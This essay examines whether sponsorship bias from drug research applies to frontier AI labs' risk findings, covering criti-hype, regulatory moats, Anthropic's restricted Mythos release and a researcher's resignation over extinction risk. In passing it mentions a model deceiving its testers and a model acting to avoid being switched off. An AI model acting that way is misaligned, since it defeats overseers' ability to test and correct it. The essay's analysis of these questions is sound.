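# Judging AI risk research when it is unclear which finding the funding lab prefers

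## The funding effect and why it needs a known direction

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach results or conclusions that suit its sponsor. It is also called funding bias, sponsorship bias or industry bias. Social scientists began to document it in the mid-1980s, when they compared drug studies funded by private companies with related studies funded by governments and nonprofit organisations. Researchers have also reported it in work on tobacco and toxic chemicals, as Krimsky (2012) recounts in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*. In *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, Nestle (2025) applied the term to trials of red meat and heart disease, two-thirds of which had links to the meat industry.

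Companies that build artificial intelligence now publish and fund research on how dangerous their own technology is. Readers can discount a drug company's trial because they know the company hoped to find that the drug works. To discount an AI company's research in the same way, they would need to know which finding the company preferred. When a company publishes a warning about its own model, readers may not know whether it would rather have published a reassurance.

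### What the drug studies found

The most thorough measurement of the funding effect comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools evidence on medical treatments. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Their main measure was the risk ratio, which here is how often something happened in company-sponsored studies divided by how often it happened in the others.

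| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
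| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If a set of independent studies produced 100 favourable efficacy results, an equal number of sponsored studies would produce about 127. Sponsored studies also drew conclusions that matched their own results less often (the figure of 0.83), which suggests that part of the effect arises when researchers interpret their results. Unfortunately, the evidence is thinnest on harms, which are the closest thing in medicine to a finding about AI risk. The interval from 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large effect in the expected direction and also with a sizeable one in the opposite direction.

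Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the usual sources of bias explained the effect. Reviewers normally assess whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, hid upcoming assignments from the staff enrolling them, kept patients and assessors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), lost patients to dropout, and reported every outcome. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these points and better on blinding. In an earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), Lexchin, Bero and colleagues estimated that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times higher in company-funded studies, yet none of the 13 papers they found on study methods rated the industry's work as poorer.

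So the sponsor's influence must mostly enter somewhere else. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* lists some possible ways: asking a question whose true answer misleads, giving the competitor's drug at a poor dose, making convenient choices in the analysis, and not reporting trials that went badly. Failing to report bad results can have a large effect. Of 38 antidepressant trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged positive, 37 were published. Of 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a favourable spin, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A reader who carefully checked each published trial would still have missed most of this.

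The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) describes an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues in which physicians were less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had funded it, even when the trial was large and well designed. Kesselheim's team found this worrying and argued that rigour should count for more than funding. That is a fair argument, but if the usual checks of rigour do not account for the gap between sponsored and independent studies, a doctor can reasonably remain somewhat sceptical of an industry-funded trial after reading a sound methods section.

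The pattern has not faded. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials probably include more successes than trials in general, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than how high they are.

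### When two companies test the same two drugs

A possible innocent explanation for much of this is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. That explanation is less convincing for head-to-head trials, which compare two active drugs, because rival manufacturers can each sponsor a comparison of the same pair.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected trials that compared the newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. They took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had funded each trial then judged which drug came out ahead overall, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's drug. When different companies tested the same two drugs,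 the winner tended to change with the sponsor. According to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, Eli Lilly funded five trials of its olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and olanzapine won all five, whereas risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded. Companies picking promising drugs to test cannot explain both sets of results, because both companies compared the same two drugs.

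Doses may explain some of it. By the mid-1990s several studies had pointed to 4 to 8 mg a day as the best range for risperidone, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Risperidone's maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while competitors allowed up to 10 or 12 mg. Some trials against olanzapine capped the drug at 15 mg, short of the 20 mg that Heres and colleagues considered most effective. But most of the problems they found were subtle, and they saw no attempt to mislead and had no proof that any particular choice had changed a result.

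*Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* (Leucht, Siafis and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, analysed outcome data instead of abstracts. In blinded trials, overall symptom scores did not favour the sponsor's drug (an average difference of 0.00, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04). Some secondary outcomes did, including negative symptoms (such as withdrawal) and the need for medication to treat movement side effects. The two analyses cover different sets of trials, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together with the 0.83 in the Cochrane review, they suggest that a sponsor's preference shows more in which outcomes authors stress than in the main measurement.

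Trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, show why direction matters. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. It found no significant difference between industry-funded trials and all others in how often the results favored the newer drug, so an analyst who made only that comparison would have reported no funding effect.

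Bero and colleagues then checked which company had funded each trial. The makers of the newer drugs had funded 65 of the trials, and 66% of these favoured the newer drug. The makers of the older drugs had funded 30, and only 3 of these favoured the newer drug. Across both groups, the newer drug won a little under half the time, which looks like impartiality, so the label "industry-funded" was useless here until each funder was matched to the finding it preferred. With other features of the trials held constant, funding from the newer drug's maker raised the odds of a favourable result about twentyfold and of a favourable conclusion about thirty-five-fold. The intervals around those figures are very wide, but even their lower ends, at roughly four and seven, are large.

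Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, argues that an association between funding and results does not establish a systematic error, and that choosing a comparator or outcome is a legitimate decision within a regulated process. His test case is ranibizumab, a drug for a common form of age-related sight loss, whose maker ran two trials and did not exaggerate the benefit. In later publicly funded research, patients who met the entry criteria for one company trial gained 9.8 letters on an eye chart, compared with 7.2 in that trial. Those who met the criteria for the other gained 10.8, compared with 11.3.

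One drug cannot settle a question about averages, and the antipsychotic trials show that individually defensible choices can still produce a misleading literature. But Roig-Loscertales is right that the evidence supports an expectation about many studies with the same kind of sponsor and does not show that any one of them is biased.

### From the sponsor to the discount

Most people make the inference without noticing that it has parts. Written out, it runs as follows.

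1. Identify who paid for the study.
2. Identify the favourable outcome, meaning the result that the sponsor would choose if it could.
3. Predict the direction of bias, meaning whether the sponsor's influence pushes the reported figure above or below the truth.
4. Discount results that lean the predicted way, and give extra weight to results that lean the other way.

The extra weight goes to reports against interest, which lawyers would recognise as statements that harm the person making them. The three trials in which the maker of an older drug paid for the study and the newer statin won are examples. Any influence those sponsors had probably did not produce that finding.

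In AI risk research, it is unclear which outcome the funder favours, and both the prediction and the discount depend on knowing this. To put a number on the discount, the philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose 2020 proposal Roig-Loscertales describes, imagines a company trial in which a new drug is three times as likely as a placebo to relieve pain. She divides the three by 2.05, which she takes as the size of the industry's bias, and gets 1.46. The divisor is crude because it is an odds ratio for how often sponsored studies come out favourable, not a measure of how far they inflate an effect, and Lundh and colleagues could not pool the evidence on inflation. Solomon also divides only because she assumes that the company wanted a high number. If it had wanted a low one, she would have to multiply instead, and the corrected figure would be 6.15.

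Even in drug research, it is sometimes hard to tell which finding the funder prefers. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) reviewed 63 animal studies of statins and hardened arteries. They found larger benefits in studies without industry funding, the reverse of what they expected. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in those studies and 0.73 in studies with some industry funding. They suggested that companies gain from low estimates before human trials begin, because a low estimate saves them from spending on a drug that will fail, and from high estimates in the human trials that lead to approval.

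That may well be true, but they proposed it after seeing the numbers, and it fits only half of them. Authors with industry funding still concluded in favour of the statin in 18 of 19 studies, against 21 of 28 for the others, which should not have happened if the companies were hoping for pessimism. If a reader may decide what the sponsor wanted after seeing what the study found, almost any finding will count as evidence of a funding effect, so the sponsor's preference has to be established first, from some source other than the result.

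### How drug approval fixes the favourable outcome

In most human drug trials, an outsider can work out what success would look like before there are any results. The product is a particular compound that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails, is written in a protocol. As Roig-Loscertales points out, a company cannot start a trial until a regulator, such as the FDA in the United States or the European Medicines Agency, has examined its plans, and the regulator may refuse or set conditions.

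Approval then turns that success into income. Ranibizumab's maker won permission to sell it on the basis of its two trials. In 2007 an injection cost $1,950 in the United States, compared with $50 for bevacizumab, a closely related cancer drug that some eye doctors were already using for the same condition without formal approval. A favourable trial is also valuable as publicity. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, Smith (2005) estimates that one is worth thousands of pages of advertising to a drug company, which may spend more than a million dollars on reprints. An outsider can therefore tell which result the company was hoping for without seeing its internal emails.

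The direction of bias can be clear even without a regulator. Tobacco companies needed no approval for second-hand smoke, but their preference was plain because a finding of harm could only cost them money. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke, in a study that Catalog of Bias summarises. The articles assessed risk rather than efficacy, and 87% of authors without ties to the industry concluded that it was harmful, compared with 6% of authors with ties.

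AI has no settled counterpart to the drug or tobacco case. A developer can change a model or its safeguards between testing and release, and again after release. Evaluators have no common endpoint that separates a safe model from a dangerous one, and no drug-style approval process requires a particular finding before a model can be sold. A finding of danger could clearly only hurt a tobacco company, but it might help an AI developer by impressing customers or leading to rules that burden competitors. A finding of safety might also help by easing a launch or reducing legal exposure.

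### Frontier labs and what they publish about risk

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A risk finding is a published result or judgement about how dangerous a model, or AI development in general, is. Labs produce or fund risk findings in several ways. They publish model reports, often called "system cards", which describe tests of what a new model can do and how it misbehaves. They commission outside organisations to run evaluations, and they give grants to academics and nonprofit groups. Their executives also talk about danger in interviews, essays and testimony to legislators.

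The evidence on the funding effect applies more directly to research that a lab conducts or funds than to its executives' opinions. Cochrane's definition of sponsorship includes both studies that companies carry out themselves and studies they fund, so a model report is roughly equivalent to a manufacturer's own trial, and a commissioned evaluation or a grant to a trial that the manufacturer pays someone else to run. An executive's opinion has no equivalent in the 75 papers. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that AI might cause a catastrophe has not chosen a comparator, masked a dose or left a trial unpublished. The risk ratio of 1.27 for drug studies is therefore not a reason to distrust the remark, though there may be other good reasons, possibly including self-interest.

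Researchers have begun to identify the sponsors of AI studies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, reviewed 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024 the share was above a third. They cite the drug literature as grounds for concern, but they counted only company ties and did not examine whether the papers favoured anyone. To do that for papers about risk, they would first have had to decide what "favoured" meant.

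Distinguishing two kinds of danger makes that decision easier. Capability risk comes from what a model can do. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, criminals might use it to break into hospitals, but a company with a lot of software to secure might want to buy it, so reporting the risk also advertises the model. Defect risk comes from a product's failings. If a model gives bad medical advice, patients may be harmed, and no customer will think better of the model for it. These are not established terms, but this report uses them because "AI risk" usually covers both kinds without distinguishing them.

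Some findings are evidence of both a failure and a skill. A model that deceives its testers has failed to do something they wanted, but deceiving them well takes skill, so a report of it may alarm some readers and impress others. In such cases, it helps to consider what a prospective customer would learn from the report separately from what a regulator or a court would learn.

Almost all the older evidence on findings of harm concerns product defects. A drug's side effects do not help to sell it, and no cigarette company could have advertised a finding that second-hand smoke causes disease. What researchers know about sponsors and reported harm therefore applies much better to problems like a chatbot's medical errors than to a lab's announcement that its new model is dangerously good at hacking.

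## How findings of high risk can benefit a frontier lab

A frontier lab that reports danger in its own technology may lose customers and attract regulators, but it can also gain in at least four ways. The report may convince investors and customers that the technology is powerful. It may create demand for protection, or for early access to a restricted model. It may lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more than the lab, and it may make the lab look like the responsible place to work. The lab can benefit in these ways without intending to, and even if the danger is real.

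### Danger as a sign of power

The usual word for warnings that also serve as advertising is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced it in 2021 to mean "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The word fits outside critics who accept a company's boasts and then worry about them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that cannot do what their sellers claim, gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who feared that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. A law written to address that fear would do little to protect a job applicant whom the same software misjudges.

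Seymour applies the word to people inside AI companies, which changes its meaning considerably. Merkley had no emotion-recognition software to sell, so he gained nothing from his mistake, if it was one.

The accusation that AI companies benefit from fear of their products predates the current models. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recounts that the journalist Brian Merchant wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that OpenAI wanted the public to be afraid because it was selling "fearsome power". Joseph Bernstein had argued similarly that alarm over disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch, since if posts on Facebook could decide the Brexit referendum and an American election, they could presumably sell products too.

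A warning can raise what an investor will pay only if the investor believes that the technology is becoming powerful enough to do enormous damage. The investor must also expect the company to sell that power before a disaster or a government stops it, and to keep competitors from taking the profits. Someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone within ten years would have little reason to buy shares in anything, so the warning works best on people who believe the technology is becoming that powerful but doubt that it will cause extinction.

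Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology could be more powerful than one that can cause extinction. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, wrote this in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. He also jokes that, for customers, an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely deal with their work emails.

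The argument that findings of high risk help a lab sell its products has a gap, because a customer has to get from "this could be catastrophic" to "this would be good at my job". Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, doubts that anyone will. He imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners so that they can never work again.

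But the microwave's danger of paralysing people is a defect that does not help it cook, whereas AI threatens jobs because it may be able to do them. That prospect will not please employees, but it might appeal to an employer deciding whether to buy the product. Smith's objection is much more convincing for the general public, among whom, as Serazio acknowledges, AI is deeply unpopular.

Ordinary advertising also gives the theory limited support. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, both fairly standard promises for business software. If talk of extinction reliably attracted ordinary customers, one would expect AI companies to use it in their commercials. The theory is more plausible for investors and large corporate buyers, who have reason to pay for raw capability and may not care much whether the public likes it.

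### Selling protection and restricted access

A company can also profit from a danger by selling protection against it. Security firms have long published reports on the threats their products stop, and most buyers understand that these are partly advertisements. A frontier lab is in a more awkward position because it may have built what customers need protection from.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the general public as too dangerous. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* called the launch striking and mostly unsettling. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The warning therefore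 also advertised the model's general ability, including to customers with no interest in security.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

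OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the technology podcast Core Memory. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark should also be discounted somewhat. It is still worth asking what would have to be true for the launch to work as marketing.

The buyer has to believe that attackers will soon have comparable tools, and that this lab's model offers a better defence than cheaper alternatives. Anthropic encouraged the first belief in its announcement by writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. That may be a sensible forecast, but a seller of protection would also want customers to believe it. Restricted access adds a further incentive to buy, because a bank that hears that JPMorganChase has the model may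 not want to go without it.

The $100 million was the value of the credits that Anthropic was giving to participants. The model's list price was $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At those rates, the credits would buy 800 billion tokens of output if participants spent them on nothing else. Providing the tokens presumably cost Anthropic less than the list price, and an organisation that builds its security work around a free model may well become a paying customer when the credits run out.

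Anthropic also gave up potential sales. It could have sold the model to everyone in April, but it did not offer a model of the same class for general use until June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A two-month delay could be expensive in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks.

We cannot tell from the choice of partners whether caution or marketing came first. A cautious lab would start with Microsoft and Google because everyone else depends on their software, and so would a lab looking for sales, because they have some of the largest budgets. Including the Linux Foundation and donating to open-source groups fit caution better, since volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to become large customers, but the $4 million in donations is small beside the $100 million in credits.

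Altman's charge could also be true even if the danger is real, because a company that sells protection against a danger has a conflict of interest when it warns about it. The model's ability to exploit flaws was a real advance, as the research organisation Epoch AI later judged, so Anthropic did not invent the hazard it was helping partners guard against.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Fear can lead to regulation. When the rules burden smaller or newer firms more, established firms gain an advantage called a regulatory moat. This usually happens because complying involves fixed costs, which stay roughly the same however much a company sells.

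Suppose a law makes every developer of advanced AI models spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork, and each developer had been making a profit of 15% of its revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Profit before the law | Cost of the law as a share of revenue | Profit after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% | $2.98 billion |
| Medium | $500 million | $75 million | 4% | $55 million |
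| Small | $100 million | $15 million | 20% | A loss of $5 million |

The expense is minor for the large developer, but the small one has to raise its prices, find patient investors or close. The law still costs the large developer $20 million, so it benefits only if it wins enough business from the firms that leave. If ten small developers close, customers who were spending $1 billion a year need a new supplier. If the large developer attracts a fifth of that spending and keeps its 15% margin, it earns another $30 million and is $10 million better off. If only five close, it earns another $15 million and is $5 million worse off than it would have been without the law.

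A lab can use warnings to gain an advantage over its rivals through regulation, but only if legislators believe that the danger is serious and that the proposed rules would reduce it. The rules must also hurt its rivals enough to make up for the lab's own costs. If the law exempts developers with revenue below $200 million, the small firm in the table pays nothing and gains an advantage over the lab.

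A lab can benefit from warnings of high risk even if the people giving them are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers could profit without speaking up.

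In AI, a researcher who fears extinction could play the Baptist and an established lab the bootlegger, and both roles may exist within one company. The researcher can be sincere even if the lab gains from the findings, so evidence of that sincerity does little to show that the lab has nothing to gain.

The record of lobbying does not fit an industry-wide plan to use regulation to limit competition. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in December 2024, reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which it describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. These companies are among those best able to absorb the fixed costs of compliance, yet their opposition suggests they did not expect the bill to protect them from competition.

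A company can, however, seek protection from competitors through one rule while opposing another. A reader's comment on the Obsolete article quotes *Open (For Business)*, a paper on the politics of open-source AI, which describes lobbying by two organisations with close ties to Microsoft. GitHub, which depends on open-source development, wanted regulators to leave open-source AI alone. OpenAI argued that developers should not openly release models above a certain level of power. Such a rule would favour companies that sell access to closed models, and arguing for it also draws attention to how powerful those models are.

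A more recent test is the confidential AI bill that Anthropic, the lab critics most often accuse of profiting from fear, had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the bill in October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

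A lab that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would normally ask for demanding rules, because rules that are cheap to follow don't drive anyone out of business. The draft is therefore poor evidence for the charge. Letting unlicensed evaluators do the tests should make testing cheaper for everyone, and the court requirement would protect developers of any size. Overriding state laws would spare companies the expense of following several sets of rules, which might help small companies with few lawyers most.

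The draft better fits a different self-interested explanation, in which a lab's warnings persuade legislators that they must act, and the lab then offers them a mild proposal. The lab gains influence over the text of the law, and its competitors may benefit from that influence too. But Anthropic may also have thought that a stricter bill would fail in Congress or work badly. To establish that the bill protects Anthropic from competition, a critic would have to show which developers it covers, how much each would spend to comply, and that it would burden Anthropic's rivals more than the rules they would otherwise face.

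### Reputation and recruitment

Warnings can also improve a lab's standing with people who already take the danger seriously, including researchers it hopes to hire. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), observers have traditionally seen Anthropic as more publicly cautious than other frontier labs, and that kind of reputation also helps with worried politicians and corporate customers.

Danger can be a reason to join a lab if a potential recruit believes that someone will build the technology regardless, and that this lab will do it more carefully than the others. Without those beliefs, it is a reason to stay away. Seymour dismisses the argument that conscientious people must develop AI before evil ones do. He traces it to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when fears of extinction were part of the justification for setting up a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

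His account has some support from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If staff believe that the alternative to their own lab is a reckless one, a frightening finding may make them work harder instead of stopping.

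The reputational benefit also helps to explain a commercial that Anthropic released in July 2026 about asking "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026) titled his article about it *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. An ad with that message makes more sense as a way to present the company as one that people can trust with a dangerous technology than as a way to sell a chatbot for everyday tasks.

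Reputation is probably also the main way a lab could gain from reporting a defect. A company that admits its chatbot gave bad medical advice may look honest, though not powerful. But the admission would help the company only if its audience believed that rival chatbots make similar mistakes and that their makers keep quiet about them, since otherwise customers would just learn which product to avoid.

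A lab that recruits people by taking danger seriously also risks that some of them will act on their beliefs. Coxon left Anthropic after four months.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

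He anticipated the accusation of criti-hype. In the passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

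Coxon's complaint was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had not called it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

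The critics made different accusations. Serazio allowed that the risks could be real and argued that a warning could be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone meant it that way. Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but called their fear a fantasy that distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, was more suspicious. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) doubted that the industry was a trustworthy guide to AI's future and argued that stories of rogue AI bring in press coverage and impress potential investors while the companies do environmental damage.

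Others reacted badly to the warning, whatever it did for Anthropic's reputation among AI safety researchers. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quoted Hubinger's estimate under a title that treats it as a threat.

### Whether the warnings are invented or inflated

One accusation is that AI companies made up the danger of extinction for their own purposes. A separate accusation is that people at the labs describe the danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. A reply can refute the first without answering the second.

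In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball comes close to accusing the AI industry of inventing the risk when he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they and other researchers with no corporate incentive were giving these warnings years before the labs existed. They also say they told Altman and Elon Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, against his push to build ever larger models.

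Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The companies clearly did not invent the idea, but they could have exaggerated it once they had something to sell, and the dates don't show whether they did. Ball may have used "imposed" to mean only that the industry pushed an existing fear to the front of public debate, which is harder to rule out.

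Marx's claim that frightening stories impress investors faces a different objection. If such stories were so good for business, one would expect more large technology companies to tell them. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Obsolete reviewed what the leaders of large technology companies had said by then and found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to have said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works.

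This refutes the idea that the whole industry invented the danger as a shared sales strategy. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic never exaggerates the danger, because the companies sell different things. Nvidia can sell chips without frightening anyone, and Meta's advertising business gains little from a reputation for building weapons. A young lab that needs enormous investment before it has profits might reasonably choose a pitch that emphasizes the danger.

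Public statements by the labs' leaders are more direct evidence of whether labs exaggerate risk. Obsolete found that Altman had begun to play down extinction as OpenAI grew, and that Amodei published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things might go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Yudkowsky and Soares add that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. These examples of leaders understating fears they had earlier expressed count against a constant policy of exaggeration, though a company could still exaggerate to investors and reassure legislators.

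Merchant had described fear as OpenAI's marketing. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (September 2026), he still rejected the idea that AI would exterminate humanity, but thought the idea might help the movement against big technology companies. If he is right, the same warning could both raise a lab's value with investors and strengthen its political opponents.

Some people suspect that employees of AI companies give warnings because they own shares. Coxon answered that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI too, and calling a company irresponsible is an unlikely way to try to raise the value of its shares.

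Many people who warn about AI risk have never had lab shares to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares mention respected academics, members of Congress and the late Pope. They also quote Lina Khan, who in 2023, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who stayed out of the big technology companies, is a better example because he has technical knowledge and is independent of the labs.

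Of the usual replies, this one is the strongest answer to the charge of inflation. If independent experts reach estimates as alarming as those from people at the labs, money cannot fully explain the labs' estimates. Khan's figure is above the 10% threshold that Hubinger gave, although a lawyer's hedged guess is a weak check on a scientist's estimate. The comparison is also weaker if the independent experts rely on evidence that the labs published, because that evidence could mislead even experts with no ties to the labs.

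Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere. Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private, which would mean their public statements are milder than their beliefs. An unnamed employee at a leading AI company gave Obsolete a similar account of motives, saying they had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found genuine concern.

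Sincere people can still overestimate a danger, especially if they work among others who share their fears and who joined the company because of them. Seymour's version of criti-hype allows for this, since he never accuses Coxon or Hubinger of lying. An employer may also benefit from letting its most worried staff voice sincere warnings freely. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned. If that is accurate, Hubinger's honesty does not explain why Anthropic was content for him to publish it.

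Finally, some readers wrongly infer that a warning must be false because it is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that whether a danger is profitable to discuss has no effect on whether it is real, and that anyone who wants to know must examine the technology. Serazio would not disagree. But this answer does not rule out invention or exaggeration in the warnings, and a reader who knows of the profit motive still has good reason to give a lab's unsupported word less weight. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend some cynicism about what technology executives say.

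Seymour does examine the technology. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that predictions of catastrophe mistake a useful way of describing the model's behaviour for a real cause of it. If he is right, the warnings are inflated even if the people giving them are honest. But he also grants that treating models as if they had goals predicts their behaviour well in a range of tests. A model that reliably acted as though it wanted to avoid being switched off could be dangerous whether or not it really wanted to. Coxon's shares are irrelevant to this disagreement, which researchers could resolve only by studying how models behave in conditions where they have not yet been tested.

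## How findings of low risk can benefit a frontier lab

The advantages of a reassuring finding are easier to see. A lab that finds little danger in a new model can release it sooner and spend less on safeguards. It may also avoid government restrictions and lawsuits, and keep customers who might otherwise worry.

### Earlier release

When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, 2026, it kept Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was largely due to the company "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic's own judgement about risk therefore largely determined when it could start charging for the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* gives the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50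 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days before the release.

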